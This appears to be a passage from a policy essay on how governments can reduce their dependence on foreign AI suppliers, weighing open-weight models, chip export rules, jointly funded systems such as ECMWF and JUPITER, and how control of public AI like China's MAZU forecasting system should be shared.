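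A British hospital or a Kenyan ministry had only one of these options, an expensive American lawsuit. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls a similar problem from 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic, President Barack Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to them, which increased alarm in other countries. Kerry thinks the embargo will likewise drive countries away from American AI, and he counts 46 governments that together already fund about 135 national AI projects.

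A government can reduce the risk by using two suppliers. If each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the chances are not independent for two American suppliers, because the same official could tell both to cut the government off. The second system therefore has to come from a supplier in another country or be one that nobody can withdraw.

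### Whether open weights are a remedy

Governments can keep using open-weight models whatever the developer or its home government decides. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that nobody can practically contain a model after publication. A health ministry running such a model can also keep patients' records on its own computers.

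The hardware needed to run the model depends on the model's size. One with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits in the 80-gigabyte memory of an Nvidia H100 chip. A ministry could afford a few such chips for a medical assistant. The strongest open models need dozens, plus engineers who can keep them running day and night. A clinic without reliable electricity would get more from a service that works on a nurse's phone.

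A government can also exert control through the supply of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule that further limited China's access to advanced chips also requires an American licence to send them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption. A Malaysian hospital could keep using the chips it had, but it might have to wait for replacements or go without.

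Most countries would also depend on foreign developers for better versions. More than a third of the national AI projects that use open models build on American ones, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a base made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, Singapore could keep using and adapting the current one. Its model would gradually fall behind, but a public service can handle that far more easily than a sudden shutdown.

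The strongest objection to open weights is that nobody can stop their misuse. How much this matters depends on the system. A model that predicts rainfall is of little use to criminals, so China could publish MAZU's forecasting models at little risk, and every user country could then keep a copy. A tutoring system based on a general-purpose model is riskier, because people could retrain it for fraud. Publishing the weights of Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at exploiting software than all but the most skilled people, would be reckless.

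Hospitals need strong tools to defend their networks, so this leaves a gap. They will have to rely on a company and its government for access to the most dangerous models. The best they can get is a firm promise of supply, and the United States has not made one. The Trump administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing new models in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

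### Systems that several governments pay for

European governments already jointly control an AI weather system. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has 23 member states, which pay in proportion to their national income and oversee its work through a council. In February 2025 it began running an AI forecasting model alongside its traditional one, and it has published the AI model's weights.

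This is probably the best existing arrangement for control, at least for the members. They set the purpose, pay for the updates and could keep running the model if the centre closed. Djibouti, which is not a member, can use the centre's model and much of its data for free, but it has no vote on whether the next version should focus more on the Horn of Africa. It has no vote in Beijing either, but MAZU's engineers have at least built something for Djibouti.

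Governments can also share the computers. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, cost about €500 million. Half came from a European partnership in which the EU and more than 30 countries fund supercomputers together, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. Machine time is divided in proportion to funding, so the European partnership allocates about half of it to applicants from its member countries, and German institutions allocate the remainder. The research centre at Jülich runs the machine.

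Researchers in a small country can use JUPITER, which their government could never have bought alone. But it contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so building its successor could require American approval. The French council wants Europe to reserve part of such machines for building its own frontier models. This would reduce dependence on foreign models but leave less computing time for science.

National projects are simpler to govern. Three Dutch non-profit organisations are building GPT-NL with a grant from their government, and no foreign partner can veto their choices. But they must pay the full cost of every new version. A shared model would suit countries with a common language, such as the French-speaking countries of West Africa, if they could agree on a budget and let each government adapt its own copy.

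### When the principles of control disagree

Control of a public AI system could go to the people it affects, to those whom the public can hold to account, or to those who know the local conditions. Under all three principles, Djibouti would control a system that issues weather warnings there, but the principles often lead to different answers.

Ethiopia uses MAZU to help manage its river basins, and the Blue Nile flows from Ethiopia into Sudan. Ethiopian hydrologists know the upper river best and their government is accountable to Ethiopians, which are both reasons for Ethiopia to control the system. But a bad forecast could also drown people in Sudan, so the Sudanese have a strong claim to see the forecasts, though they do not need to run the system. If Ethiopia used the forecasts to decide when to release water from its dam, Sudan should also have a say in the rules for those releases.

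Control is harder to assign when an AI system scans hospital records for signs of a new epidemic. The national health ministry understands its own hospitals, but it may want to hide an outbreak to protect trade and tourism, as Chinese officials did with SARS in 2002 and 2003. Neighbouring countries would suffer from the delay. In response to SARS, governments agreed in 2005 that the World Health Organization could act on reports from other sources and ask a government to confirm them. An AI system could apply this principle by sending serious alerts to the ministry and the WHO at the same time, without sharing patients' names.

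National control can also fail people inside the country. The Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefits with an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Dutch officials knew the local conditions and voters could remove them, but the families were a minority and many had already been ruined. Schools could have a similar problem if a ministry told a shared tutoring system to leave out a minority's history. Because a vote would not be enough in either case, the affected people need a right to see how the system treated them and to appeal to an independent body.

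The embargo on Fable 5 raises the opposite difficulty, because sometimes one authority has to act quickly. If Fable 5 had really enabled attacks on power grids, waiting for every affected country to agree would have taken too long, and only Anthropic and the US government could have stopped it in time. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear, transparent procedures. An emergency order could expire after, say, 14 days unless officials gave reasons to a court, and foreign customers could have the right to challenge it there. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this rule officials would have had to justify it at least once.

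It makes sense to divide the powers over MAZU. Each user country should choose its own warning thresholds, own its data and keep a copy of the models that runs without China. China should keep improving the system, since few user countries could, but it should let them stay on an older version. Neighbours should receive warnings about shared rivers and storms. If China wants to end the service, it should have to give at least a year's notice, enough to cover a full rainy season while the country finds a replacement. These terms would burden China very little, and governments negotiating one of the 30 new installations could ask for them before they sign.
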